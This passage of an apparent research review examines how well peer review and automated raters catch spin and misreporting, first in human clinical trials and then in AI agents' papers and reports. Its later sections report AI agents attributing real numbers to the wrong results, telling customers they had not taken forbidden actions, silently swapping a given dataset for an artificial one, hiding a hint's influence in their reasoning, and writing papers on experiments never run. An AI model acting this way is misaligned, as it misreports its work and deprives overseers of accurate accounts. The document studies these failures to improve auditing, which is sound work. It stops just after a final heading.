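Authors' own accounts are similarly mixed. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed researchers who had published randomized trials in 18 leading journals about the changes editors and reviewers had requested. Of the 258 who replied, 60 had been asked to change their overall conclusion. Of these, 53 were asked to be more cautious and only two to make a stronger claim. Nearly all the authors complied.

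However, 94 authors had received requests for extra analyses, and 83 of them complied. About half of the 94 said they wanted to avoid rejection. In 72 of the 94 cases (77%), the published article didn't indicate that the extra analyses were unplanned, so readers can't tell planned tests from ones that a reviewer thought of after seeing the results. The paper's abstract gives the 77% as the share of analyses that weren't in the protocol, but the survey question was about whether the article disclosed that they were unplanned.

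Only 29% of the invited authors replied, and all of them had succeeded in publishing. Authors also can't report faults that nobody noticed, so the survey is better evidence about correcting faults than about detecting them.

### Asking people to take more care

The remedy that takes the least editorial effort is to ask authors to remove the spin themselves. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested such a request, aimed at the conclusions of abstracts, in a randomized trial at *BMJ Open* and found no significant effect. In a 2016 trial, a writing tool for authors also failed to make published articles more complete.

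Journals can instead remind reviewers what to check. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomized trials of such reminders. The first used CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomized trial should contain, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments. Reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email listing the ten most important and poorly reported items and asking them to check each one. The second trial did the same for published trial protocols, using a similar checklist called SPIRIT.

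The reminders to reviewers made little difference to the published articles. In the CONSORT trial, which involved seven journals and 243 published articles, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the reminder and 66.6% when they hadn't. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In the SPIRIT trial, with 178 published protocols, the difference was 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3).

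These trials measured completeness rather than spin, so an article could contain all ten items and still oversell its result. But they are useful because the researchers later read the reviews to find out where the process had failed. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal*, had access to the reviews of 533 manuscripts from the two trials. Reviewers who received the reminder questioned more items. At least one reviewer asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder, compared with 13.1% without it.

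Ramirez and colleagues argue that two things then diluted this effect, namely rejected manuscripts and requests that authors didn't carry out. In their calculation, the difference of 8.0 points falls to 4.2 when only requests about published manuscripts count, and to 2.6 when only successful requests count. But they divide by all 533 manuscripts at every step, including the rejected ones. Dividing by the 302 published manuscripts gives a different result:

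| Share of the ten items | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned by a reviewer, all manuscripts | 21.1% | 13.1% | 8.0 |
| Questioned by a reviewer, published manuscripts | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.6 |
| Questioned and then adequately reported, published manuscripts | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 |

On this calculation, rejection hardly matters. It also couldn't explain the failure of the original trials, because those trials measured reporting only in published articles. Most of the loss happens at the correction stage, where authors adequately reported only about 55% of the questioned items, with or without the reminder.

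The remaining gain of 4.6 points is about half an item per article, and some of those items might have improved without a request. The two trials were too small to distinguish such a gain from none, since their confidence intervals include both. They do rule out a gain of one item out of ten, which the researchers had decided would be worthwhile.

The reminders also made reviewers more likely to write that all the items were adequately reported, an effect a journal might not want. A reviewer wrote this for 14.3% of the manuscripts with a reminder, compared with 4.5% of the others. Some of those assurances may have been correct, but on average, authors had inadequately reported a third of the CONSORT items and more than half of the SPIRIT items.

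### Showing reviewers the registry

A reviewer has to check a trial's registry entry to catch switched outcomes, and most don't. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed trial authors and journal reviewers, 676 of whom had reviewed a clinical trial in the previous two years. Of these, 232 (34%) had looked at the registry entry for the most recent trial they reviewed.

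Of the 232 reviewers who looked at the registry, 206 (89%) said they had mentioned discrepancies in their reviews, and 46 said they had advised the editor not to accept the manuscript. Those who hadn't looked most often cited a missing registration number or a lack of time. About a quarter of them doubted that the registry would be useful, and thirteen assumed that the journal had already checked. Only a quarter of the 676 respondents thought it was the reviewer's job to compare the manuscript with its registry entry.

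The survey probably overstates how often reviewers check. Only 37.5% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who care about registration may have been more willing to reply. Many of the reviewers also worked for very prestigious journals.

If inconvenience is the obstacle, journals could give reviewers the information. Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this at 13 medical journals in the PRE-REPORT trial, described in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. All the journals began with their usual practice and then switched, in random order, to sending reviewers a one-off data sheet. The sheet showed whether and when the investigators had registered the trial under review, when they had started enrolling patients, and what the registered primary outcome was at that point. The reviewers didn't know they were part of an experiment.

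The journals published 173 of the 419 manuscripts. Under the usual practice, 40 of 105 articles (38%) had a primary outcome that matched a clear outcome registered in advance, compared with 27 of 68 (40%) with the data sheet. The difference estimated with a statistical model was −6 percentage points, slightly worse with the data sheet (90% confidence interval −27 to 15). The trial therefore provides no evidence of a benefit, though it can't exclude a moderate one.

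The measure of success was also hard for reviewers to influence. Of the 173 published trials, 49 had registered late and seven had not registered at all. These 56 articles would have failed the test whatever the reviewers wrote, because registration had to come before the trial started. A journal could have prevented this only by rejecting the manuscript. Among the 117 trials registered in advance, 67 (57%) passed. The other 50 had a different outcome or an unclear registry entry, and a reviewer could have asked at least some of their authors for an explanation.

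PRE-REPORT might not have counted an explanation as a success, because it measured whether the published outcome matched the registry, which is a stricter goal than honest reporting. If a reviewer noticed a changed outcome and the authors then disclosed the change, readers would be better off, but the outcomes still wouldn't match. The main result also doesn't show whether reviewers ignored the data sheet or authors ignored the reviewers. In their 2022 paper on the trial, Jones and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to the intervention "as implemented here".

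### Reviewers who only compare

Reviewers may do better if comparison is their only task. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. After a short online course, each examined one manuscript using COBPeer, a tool that guided them through eight areas of the CONSORT checklist and then prompted them to compare the manuscript's primary outcome with the registered one. Pairs of experienced researchers assessed the same manuscripts to provide the correct answers.

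The juniors caught 61% of the switched primary outcomes, while the journals' own reviewers had caught 11%. For incomplete reporting, the figures were 86% and 20%. The 11% is well below what the survey by Mathieu and colleagues would suggest, even though a switch counted as caught if any of a manuscript's journal reviewers mentioned it.

The juniors also raised many more false alarms, correctly clearing 77% of the manuscripts without a switched outcome, compared with 98% for the usual reviewers. These percentages are consistent with about 36 switched outcomes among the 119 manuscripts. In that case, the juniors made about 41 accusations, of which 22 were right, and the usual reviewers made about six, of which four were right. A journal that rejected manuscripts because of the juniors' accusations would treat many authors unfairly. If it only asked for an explanation, wrongly accused authors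 would have to do little more than write a short reply.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the tool. The juniors were explicitly told to compare two documents, while the usual reviewers had to judge a whole manuscript and may never have opened the registry, so the study compares two tasks more than two kinds of reviewer. It also measured only detection, and because nobody sent the juniors' findings to the authors, it can't show whether the articles would have improved.

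The TARG Meta-Research Group (2022), in *Discrepancy review*, went further and sent such findings to authors. The group, which also produced the large survey of registry discrepancies described earlier, compared 21 manuscripts with their registrations and wrote a list of recommendations for each. It wanted authors to disclose changes, not necessarily to undo them.

Journals later published 12 of the 21 manuscripts, whose authors had received 59 comments in total. The authors fully addressed 31 comments, partly addressed 10, and didn't address 17. The remaining comment turned out to be unnecessary. Six sets of authors dealt with all or nearly all of their comments, while three largely ignored theirs and accounted for 13 of the 17 unaddressed comments. One of those three may never have known it was supposed to respond, because of an apparent misunderstanding at the journal.

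Articles could still contain discrepancies after authors addressed most of the comments. Only two of the published articles were main reports of clinical trials, and both still had at least one undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome. The journals invited the discrepancy reviewer to check the revision for only three of the 21 manuscripts. A second check might have caught changes that authors had made too vaguely or not at all.

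The work also took more judgement than the group had expected. In the first version, reviewers coded 18 features of each study, from hypotheses to the handling of missing data. This took a median of 105 minutes for clinical trials and 210 minutes for studies registered on the Open Science Framework, a general research archive. The registrations were often too vague to code in such detail, and the reviewers frequently disagreed. The group then switched to eight broad questions, which cut the median times to 28 and 50 minutes.

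Even so, the reviewers barely agreed on how much the discrepancies mattered. When two of them independently rated how important it was to fix a manuscript's discrepancies, Cohen's kappa was 0.05, about what chance would produce. For the published versions it was −0.21, which is worse than chance, but with only seven articles that may be bad luck. Their written reports were more alike and usually identified the same serious problems. The raters also settled their disagreements easily, often because one had seen something the other had missed. A second reader may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for rating their importance.

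The study had no control group, so it can't show that discrepancy review improves articles. Authors might have made some of the changes anyway, or at the request of an ordinary reviewer. The setting was also favourable, because the editor-in-chief of the journal that supplied 18 of the manuscripts belonged to the research group. Only two of the 18 invited journals sent any manuscripts. The group estimates that a trial would need just 49 manuscripts in each arm to detect a fall in primary outcome discrepancies from 33% to 10%, but the 10% is a guess.

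Speich and colleagues cite two randomized trials of a related approach, in which an additional expert reviewer persistently checked whether authors had followed the reporting guidelines. Both found that articles became much more complete. The reminder emails had asked ordinary reviewers to do the same job, so the expert's persistence and specialization probably mattered more than knowing what to look for. Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire such experts, although this costs much more than sending an email. Neither trial studied spin, and an inflated conclusion is harder to point to than a missing item.

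### A funder that can insist on changes

Journals can reject a manuscript, and its authors can then send it somewhere else unchanged. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of medical research, has to publish a final report on every project it funds, so it can't reject a report for being weak or having dull results. Instead, an editor sends the report back until it meets PCORI's standards. The authors must cover every aim and outcome in the agreed protocol and have up to 15,000 words to do so.

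Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues examined the feedback on 64 PCORI reports in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (2021). Reviewers or editors had objected to spin in 55 of them (86%). Most often, the reports' authors had emphasized statistically significant results over the planned outcomes. One reviewer questioned the use of "robust" to describe an outcome.

By the researchers' count, authors addressed the comments on 47 of the 55 reports (85%). They changed the text of 38 reports (69%) and, for the other nine, persuaded the raters, and apparently the editors, that no change was necessary. PCORI accepted the remaining eight reports although their authors had not dealt with all the comments. The raters could also be generous. When a reviewer asked for the abstract to include a warning about a possible bias, and the authors put it in the discussion section instead, the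 raters counted the comment as addressed, even though someone who read only the abstract would not have seen the warning.

Nobody independently counted the reports that contained spin, so the 86% isn't a detection rate. Reviewers may have missed examples, as they did in the journals. The raters judged only whether authors had responded to the comments, not whether the final reports were free of spin. The study had no comparison group, and its first author, who rated some of the reports, was an associate editor in PCORI's review process. The study is good evidence that a funder with power over the final text can get authors to revise it, but weaker evidence about how misleading the revised reports still are.

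The researchers then checked whether the corrections had reached the journals. They found 44 articles in which the spin that PCORI's reviewers had criticized could also have appeared, and it did appear in 27 (61%). Authors who had already received PCORI's feedback when the journal accepted their article did little better than the rest:

| When the journal accepted the article | Articles that could contain the criticized spin | Articles that did |
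| --- | --- | --- |
| Before PCORI's feedback | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| After PCORI's feedback | 24 | 14 (58%) |

The date of one further article was unclear. The pattern was the same for projects whose authors had addressed all of PCORI's comments, with the same spin in 8 of 15 earlier articles and 11 of 20 later ones. Some authors therefore removed a claim from their report to the funder but kept it in their journal article.

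With numbers this small, a fairly large effect could go undetected. Some authors may also have submitted their article before they received the feedback, even though the journal accepted it afterwards, and the report and article didn't necessarily have the same authors. But PCORI controlled only its own report, and the result fits the idea that correcting a document helps only the people who read it. More people probably read the journal article.

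When authors wouldn't revise an important point, PCORI has occasionally published the report with a statement that it disagrees with the findings or their interpretation, and invited the authors to reply. The statement doesn't correct the text, but it tells readers about the problem PCORI found.

### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

All of these checks begin after the authors know their results and have reasons to make them look good. In a registered report, the main review happens before data collection, when researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check whether they did so and whether the conclusions follow from the data. Researchers can add other analyses but have to label them as unplanned.

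The best-known evidence on results comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis in each paper received support in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

It is hard to believe that honest tests would produce a 96% rate of positive results. Researchers would have to be right about nearly everything they test and run nearly every study on enough people to detect the effect. Many negative results probably never appear in ordinary journals because researchers don't submit them or editors don't want them. Researchers may also report selectively. Registered reports discourage both practices because a negative result can't prevent publication and reviewers can compare the article with the original plan.

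Some of the 52-point gap must have causes other than the registered-report format. Researchers chose the format themselves, and they may have used it for hypotheses they doubted. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people were sceptical of the original result. Because studies weren't randomly assigned to the format, nobody can say how much of the gap it caused.

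The comparison also counts results without measuring how authors describe them. An author who is guaranteed publication may still want attention, and could call a negative result "promising" in the abstract. Reviewers would have to catch that at the second stage by checking the conclusions against the data, which ordinary reviewers did poorly in the 128 non-randomized studies.

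## How reliable are automated raters?

Junior reviewers whose only task was to compare manuscripts with registry entries caught far more switched outcomes than ordinary reviewers did. But nobody could hire enough people to read everything a popular model writes, so software would have to do most of the comparing. Software can already approve some claims reliably. In one careful test, a program's approvals were right 92% of the time, although it could approve only 23% of the numbers in agents' papers. Software is much worse at showing that a claim is false, and the rate of misreporting it finds depends heavily on which program or model does the rating. When two language models graded the same 30 papers by the same criteria, one passed twice as many as the other.

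### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* examined agents' papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, together with the three entries in the agent's result files that matched it best, and could also consult the other files. They excluded 45 of the 256 because these were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 got one of three labels:

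| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs in the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files. The sample contained too many easily verified numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

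One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but this was the baseline's score. Another presented a standard deviation as an error rate. A third reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry recorded that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

The last example shows why the four-in-five figure is weak evidence that agents misattribute numbers instead of inventing them. An agent's files can contain thousands of values, so an invented number may match one by accident. When the researchers altered the final digits of 1,351 reported numbers, 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. A similar share of the 53 unsupported numbers would probably appear there even if agents had invented them all. Better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches were closely related to the claim,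 like the baseline's fidelity. The researchers say a few numbers matched unrelated lines, but they don't count how many fell into each pattern.

For the same reason, a program can't verify a number just by searching for it. When the researchers tried this on two sets of labelled papers, the search accepted all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 95% of the unsupported ones in one set and 87% in the other.

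### How the checker works

The researchers built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model:

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists the values in the agent's result files, with their labels. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent typed isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
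3. It finds every listed value that rounds to the reported number, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well each match fits the text around the reported number.
5. It repeats the search and scoring for ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one.

The score depends on shared words. If $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, then

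$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the paper's text has nine relevant words and the entry has four. If they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × 3), or about 0.32. If they share only one, the score is about 0.10, below the checker's threshold of 0.12.

The decoys guard against coincidence. For a reported value of 0.8749, they include 0.8747 and 0.8751. If a false value also matches an entry whose label fits the text, a good fit for the true value means little. When $m$ of the ten decoys score at least as well as the reported number, the checker calculates

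$$p = \frac{1 + m}{11}$$

and certifies the number only if $p$ is at most 0.1. In practice, the number has to beat every decoy.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a quantum system. The best match was an entry labeled as that entropy, with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result. The human label for this result was "wrong source".

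On the labelled numbers, the decoy test added little to the word score. Without decoys, the checker would have certified 103 numbers, of which 95 were traceable. The decoy test removed 17 traceable numbers and only one unsupported one. But it cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%, so it would be more useful if an agent had made its numbers up.

### Uncertified doesn't mean false

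With both tests in place, the checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable (92%; 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed its thresholds before they labelled anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels.

A number may be sound even if the checker doesn't certify it. In the papers the researchers set aside for a final test, the checker certified an estimated 23% of the numbers. Across the whole sample, it left 126 numbers uncertified, but 80 of these (63%) were traceable, so an auditor who treated all 126 as false would be wrong about most of them.

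This can happen with the invented image classifier. Suppose the log labels each of its 12 scores "test accuracy", and the agent reports the best one, 82.4%. The decoys include three other runs' scores, 82.0%, 81.8% and 81.4%, whose labels fit the claim just as well. That makes $p$ 4/11, or about 0.36, so the checker doesn't certify the number even though it is in the log. A more lenient checker would certify it, but this would show only that the run took place, and the reader still wouldn't know about the other 11.

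Of 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed, the researchers attributed six misses to such clusters of similar results. For 13, the right entry outscored the decoys but fell just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once. For the other 18, the checker scored a different entry higher.

The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two annotators independently labelled 48 numbers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75. This rose to 0.89 after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 matched, and all five changes were towards "wrong source". The checker's true precision may therefore be a little below 92%.

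### Fixed rules and a language model

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide and the evidence that the annotators had seen, and had it label the same numbers. They compared the methods on 129 numbers that they hadn't used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Traceable numbers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
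| Search for the value | 127 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 98% | 54% |

The 54% flatters the checker, because the sample over-represents numbers it certifies. Its true figure is probably a little over a third.

Of the 211 numbers, 53 were unsupported. Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of those, and the checker accepted seven. Opus 5.5 also accepted many more of the traceable numbers, so in the table an approval from either one is equally likely to be right. The difference in how many unsupported numbers they accepted matters more to an auditor who is looking for faults. All 19 that Opus 5.5 accepted were misattributed, meaning real numbers in the wrong place, and it accepted 40% of the numbers of that kind.

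The two methods work better together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, compared with 40 of the 50 that only Opus 5.5 accepted. An auditor could let the checker approve what it can, use the language model to sort the rest, and have people review the numbers that neither accepts. Opus 5.5 wasn't working independently, though, because the checker had found the candidate entries for it.

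### When judges disagree

The official judge of *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, graded whole papers and passed 21 of the 135 on integrity. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria. Astra had passed six of the 30, and Opus 5.5 passed 12, including five of Astra's six. The two models agreed on 22 of the 30 papers, a kappa of about 0.39.

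Running the same judge again would not have revealed the problem, because Astra's four verdicts on each paper were unanimous on 90% of the individual criteria. The judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's next and the open-weight models last, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate. However, 30 papers are too few to establish either very precisely.

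Each judge graded some agents from its own company. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Astra towards all three groups of agents. The gap was largest for Anthropic's agents, whose failure rate was 8.6 percentage points lower under Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's agents the gap was only 2.2 points, but Astra had failed them on just 3.5% of criteria, which left little room for Opus 5.5 to be more lenient. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Nobody checked the disputed verdicts by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files.

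A judge of whole papers can also miss what a check of individual numbers finds. Astra gave Opus 5.5's papers about the same integrity scores as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers and 63% in Sol's. Astra had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and the researchers hypothesize that it examined little beyond the headline figures. However, a reading of 14 uncertified numbers from Opus 5.5's papers found that some were traceable.

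Even LLM judges that agree well with people can give different rates. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. Software checked the action logs for broken rules, such as a refund after the time limit, and two LLM judges classified what the agents had told the customers. Some agents had taken a forbidden action and told the customer they hadn't. On these denials, the judges' kappas with a blind human check were 0.81 and 0.92. Still, the judge that found more denials reported them in 41.3% of the violations, while both judges found them in only 26.1%. Because software establishes what the agent did, as it also does in OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues), the judges can still disagree only about how to read the agent's message.

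Judges can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that penalised agents for reporting a teammate's error, treating the error as the agent's own claim. Three new judges largely reproduced its verdicts when they counted every mention of an error, with kappas of 0.65–0.72. When they counted only errors that the agent itself asserted, the kappas fell to 0.36–0.41. In an audit, a judge like the original could mark down an agent for disclosing that a subagent had made a mistake.

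A judge that does well on one kind of text may do worse on another. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared judges with a human coder on humanitarian situation reports. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement with the coder, measured by kappa, was 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on machine-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. Each figure comes from only about 50 items, but the drops are a good reason not to assume that a judge that did well on journal abstracts will also do well on agents' reports.

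Using two different models may catch more faults than using one twice. In an experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two different reviewers caught 57% of planted errors, while two passes by one reviewer caught 43%. However, the added reviewer may simply have been more capable, and the experiment's records were partly unverified.

### What counts as admitting an influence

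Raters can also disagree because they apply different definitions. Young took 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open models had switched to a wrong answer after seeing a hint, and used three classifiers to decide whether the working reasoning acknowledged it:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it had missed, found one in 82.6%.
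- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The first figure is doubtful because Young's results for each type of hint imply a rate of about 82% for the pattern search. The other two figures are consistent with those results.

The combined method and Sonnet differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points on a single model. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. A developer could therefore make either model look unusually candid by choosing the classifier that ranks it higher.

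The disagreement was greatest for hints from a professor. The combined method found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found one, and in two cases only Sonnet did. Young gives the example of a model that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it "also" arrives at B. A pattern search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't because the model presents the professor's view as incidental.

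Young considers both readings defensible. But in these cases the model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. Sonnet's stricter reading is better for judging whether the reasoning explains the answer. In an audit of public summaries, merely mentioning the hint still has some value, since a user who knows about the professor can allow for the influence.

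Young suggests that comparing the working reasoning with the answer may be more robust, because it avoids judging whether a mention mattered. Only a simple keyword comparison avoids that judgment, and it would pass an answer in which the model named the professor but denied being influenced. An auditor who wanted to catch that answer would again have to decide which mentions count. Young had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the classifiers differ but not which is most accurate.

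### Can language models recognise spin?

A text can mislead even when all its numbers are traceable, so an automated audit also needs to recognise spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the 60 abstracts from the SPIIN trial, half with spin and half without. Average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Models with extra medical training did no better than general ones. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

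Even the models that were good at spotting spin were more easily swayed by it than clinicians. When the models rated a treatment's benefit from 0 to 10, their ratings were 3.38 points higher on average for the abstracts with spin. The difference for the clinicians in SPIIN was only 0.71 points. Instructing a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the models' difference to 1.14 points, a bigger improvement than telling it whether the abstract contained spin. An LLM judge that reads an agent's flattering report may need a similar instruction.

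Yun and colleagues also tested the models on 150 abstracts from other fields that had contained spin, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the spin. Average accuracy fell to 60%, and the best model reached 77%. The rewriting may partly explain the drop, since GPT-4o could have left some of the spin in.

Clear instructions seem to help. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. On 60 abstracts from SPIIN, the model caught all the spin and wrongly flagged 9% of the neutral versions. It then flagged 296 of 663 psychiatry abstracts (44.6%). If its error rates stayed the same, the true share would be about 39%, and roughly one flag in eight would be false. But the error rates could easily have changed, because the test abstracts all came from cancer trials that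 had missed their primary outcome, and the psychiatry set wasn't restricted to trials that had failed this way.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) tested for spin without defining it. They asked a model whether a trial had met its primary outcome, first giving it only the abstract's conclusions and then the full abstract. If the model answered yes from the conclusions but no from the full abstract, the conclusions were probably misleading. They tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 on 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had failed, and o1 was the most accurate.

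With o1, the method flagged ten of 104 trials. Six had conclusions that didn't mention the primary outcome, and two more emphasised a subgroup or mixed up primary and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms because the model mistook the standard treatment for the new one. The flagged share is far below the usual rates of spin in failed trials. The method catches only conclusions that make a failure look like a success, so it would miss one that admitted the failure but called the treatment "promising". It would be easy to adapt to agents by comparing what a model infers from the closing message with what it infers from the execution record.

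### Spotting changed outcomes

Software should detect outcome switching more easily than spin, because the rater only has to compare two descriptions. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* tested whether four small open models from 2024 or earlier (OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B, BioMistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) could tell if a planned outcome and a reported one were the same. A vote of three of them was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for 79%.

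The voting system had an F1 score of 0.78, a measure that combines the share of matching pairs it found with the share of its reported matches that were correct. Older language models that other researchers had trained for the task scored 0.87 to 0.90, on a somewhat easier version of the data. The small models were also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. When the researchers told them to require all the details of the planned outcome, the share of matching pairs that Llama recognised fell from 58% to 33%.

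The voting system missed about 21% of the matching pairs, so it would wrongly flag about two outcomes in an article that had faithfully reported ten. A person would also have to extract the outcomes from the documents first, because the system compares only prepared pairs.

Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, got better results with GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. They compared the outcomes that 150 trials had registered in advance with those listed in the same registry after the results were in. The models had to break each outcome into parts, such as the measurement, the cutoff and the time point, before comparing them. The models found 195 of 203 missing outcomes, 422 of 431 added ones, and every switch between primary and secondary. The estimated cost was $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

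When an outcome appeared in both versions, the system caught 97% of the changes to its description, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. But 84% of these outcomes had changed, so flagging all of them would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about a quarter of the outcomes that hadn't changed. Many of the real changes only made a vague entry more complete, so a person would still have to decide which ones could mislead a reader.

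## Would an audit modelled on peer review detect the gaps?

An audit modelled on peer review would probably detect many of the gaps if its reviewers could read the record of the model's reasoning, but few if they saw only the summary. Experiments on AI-written papers directly support this. Journals have also tried having reviewers only compare documents, requiring authors to file plans in advance, and letting editors refuse to publish. Most of the evidence on these measures still comes from human authors, who may respond differently from models.

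| Design | Could catch | Would miss | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reader gets only the summary | Claims that the summary's own figures contradict | Most omissions, unreported runs, overclaims and invented justifications | Experiments on models |
| A reader also gets the record | Wrong numbers, unreported runs, work the agent never did | Facts scattered across a long record, and anything the record lacks | Experiments on models |
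| A rater only compares the two | The same faults, probably more of them | A flattering view that the record shares | Analogy from journals |
| Someone fixes a plan beforehand | Outcome switching, unreported runs | Favourable wording, and faults in jobs with no clear goal | Mostly analogy |
| A reviewer can block release | Nothing new, but someone has to correct the gaps found | Gaps that nobody found, and copies of the claim elsewhere | Mostly analogy |

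### Paper alone or paper with logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, tested the first two designs. It used projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had a particular flaw. In one condition it got only the paper, and in the other it also got the code and logs. There were 200 cases for each of four flaws, half of which had the flaw.

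| Flaw | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with code and logs | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into development | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the study, where the figures are 53.7% and 81.5%.

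Picking the best result afterwards is the flaw closest to selective reporting, and to the invented agent that reported the best of its 12 runs. Giving the judge the code and logs doubled the share of these cases it caught and barely increased false alarms. The other flaws are less direct evidence about misleading summaries. Leaking test data into development, for example, is a fault in the work and becomes a gap only if the paper doesn't disclose it. The researchers also inserted some of the flaws by hand, changing the code and logs to match, and such flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

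One paper written by Agent Laboratory shows why the text alone is so uninformative. The researchers had given the system a dataset, but it made an artificial one instead. According to its logs, it did this to speed up training or prototyping. The paper didn't mention the substitution, so even a careful reader could not have detected it.

Someone who reads only the summary can also be too easily impressed. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers.

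### Finding the right line in the record

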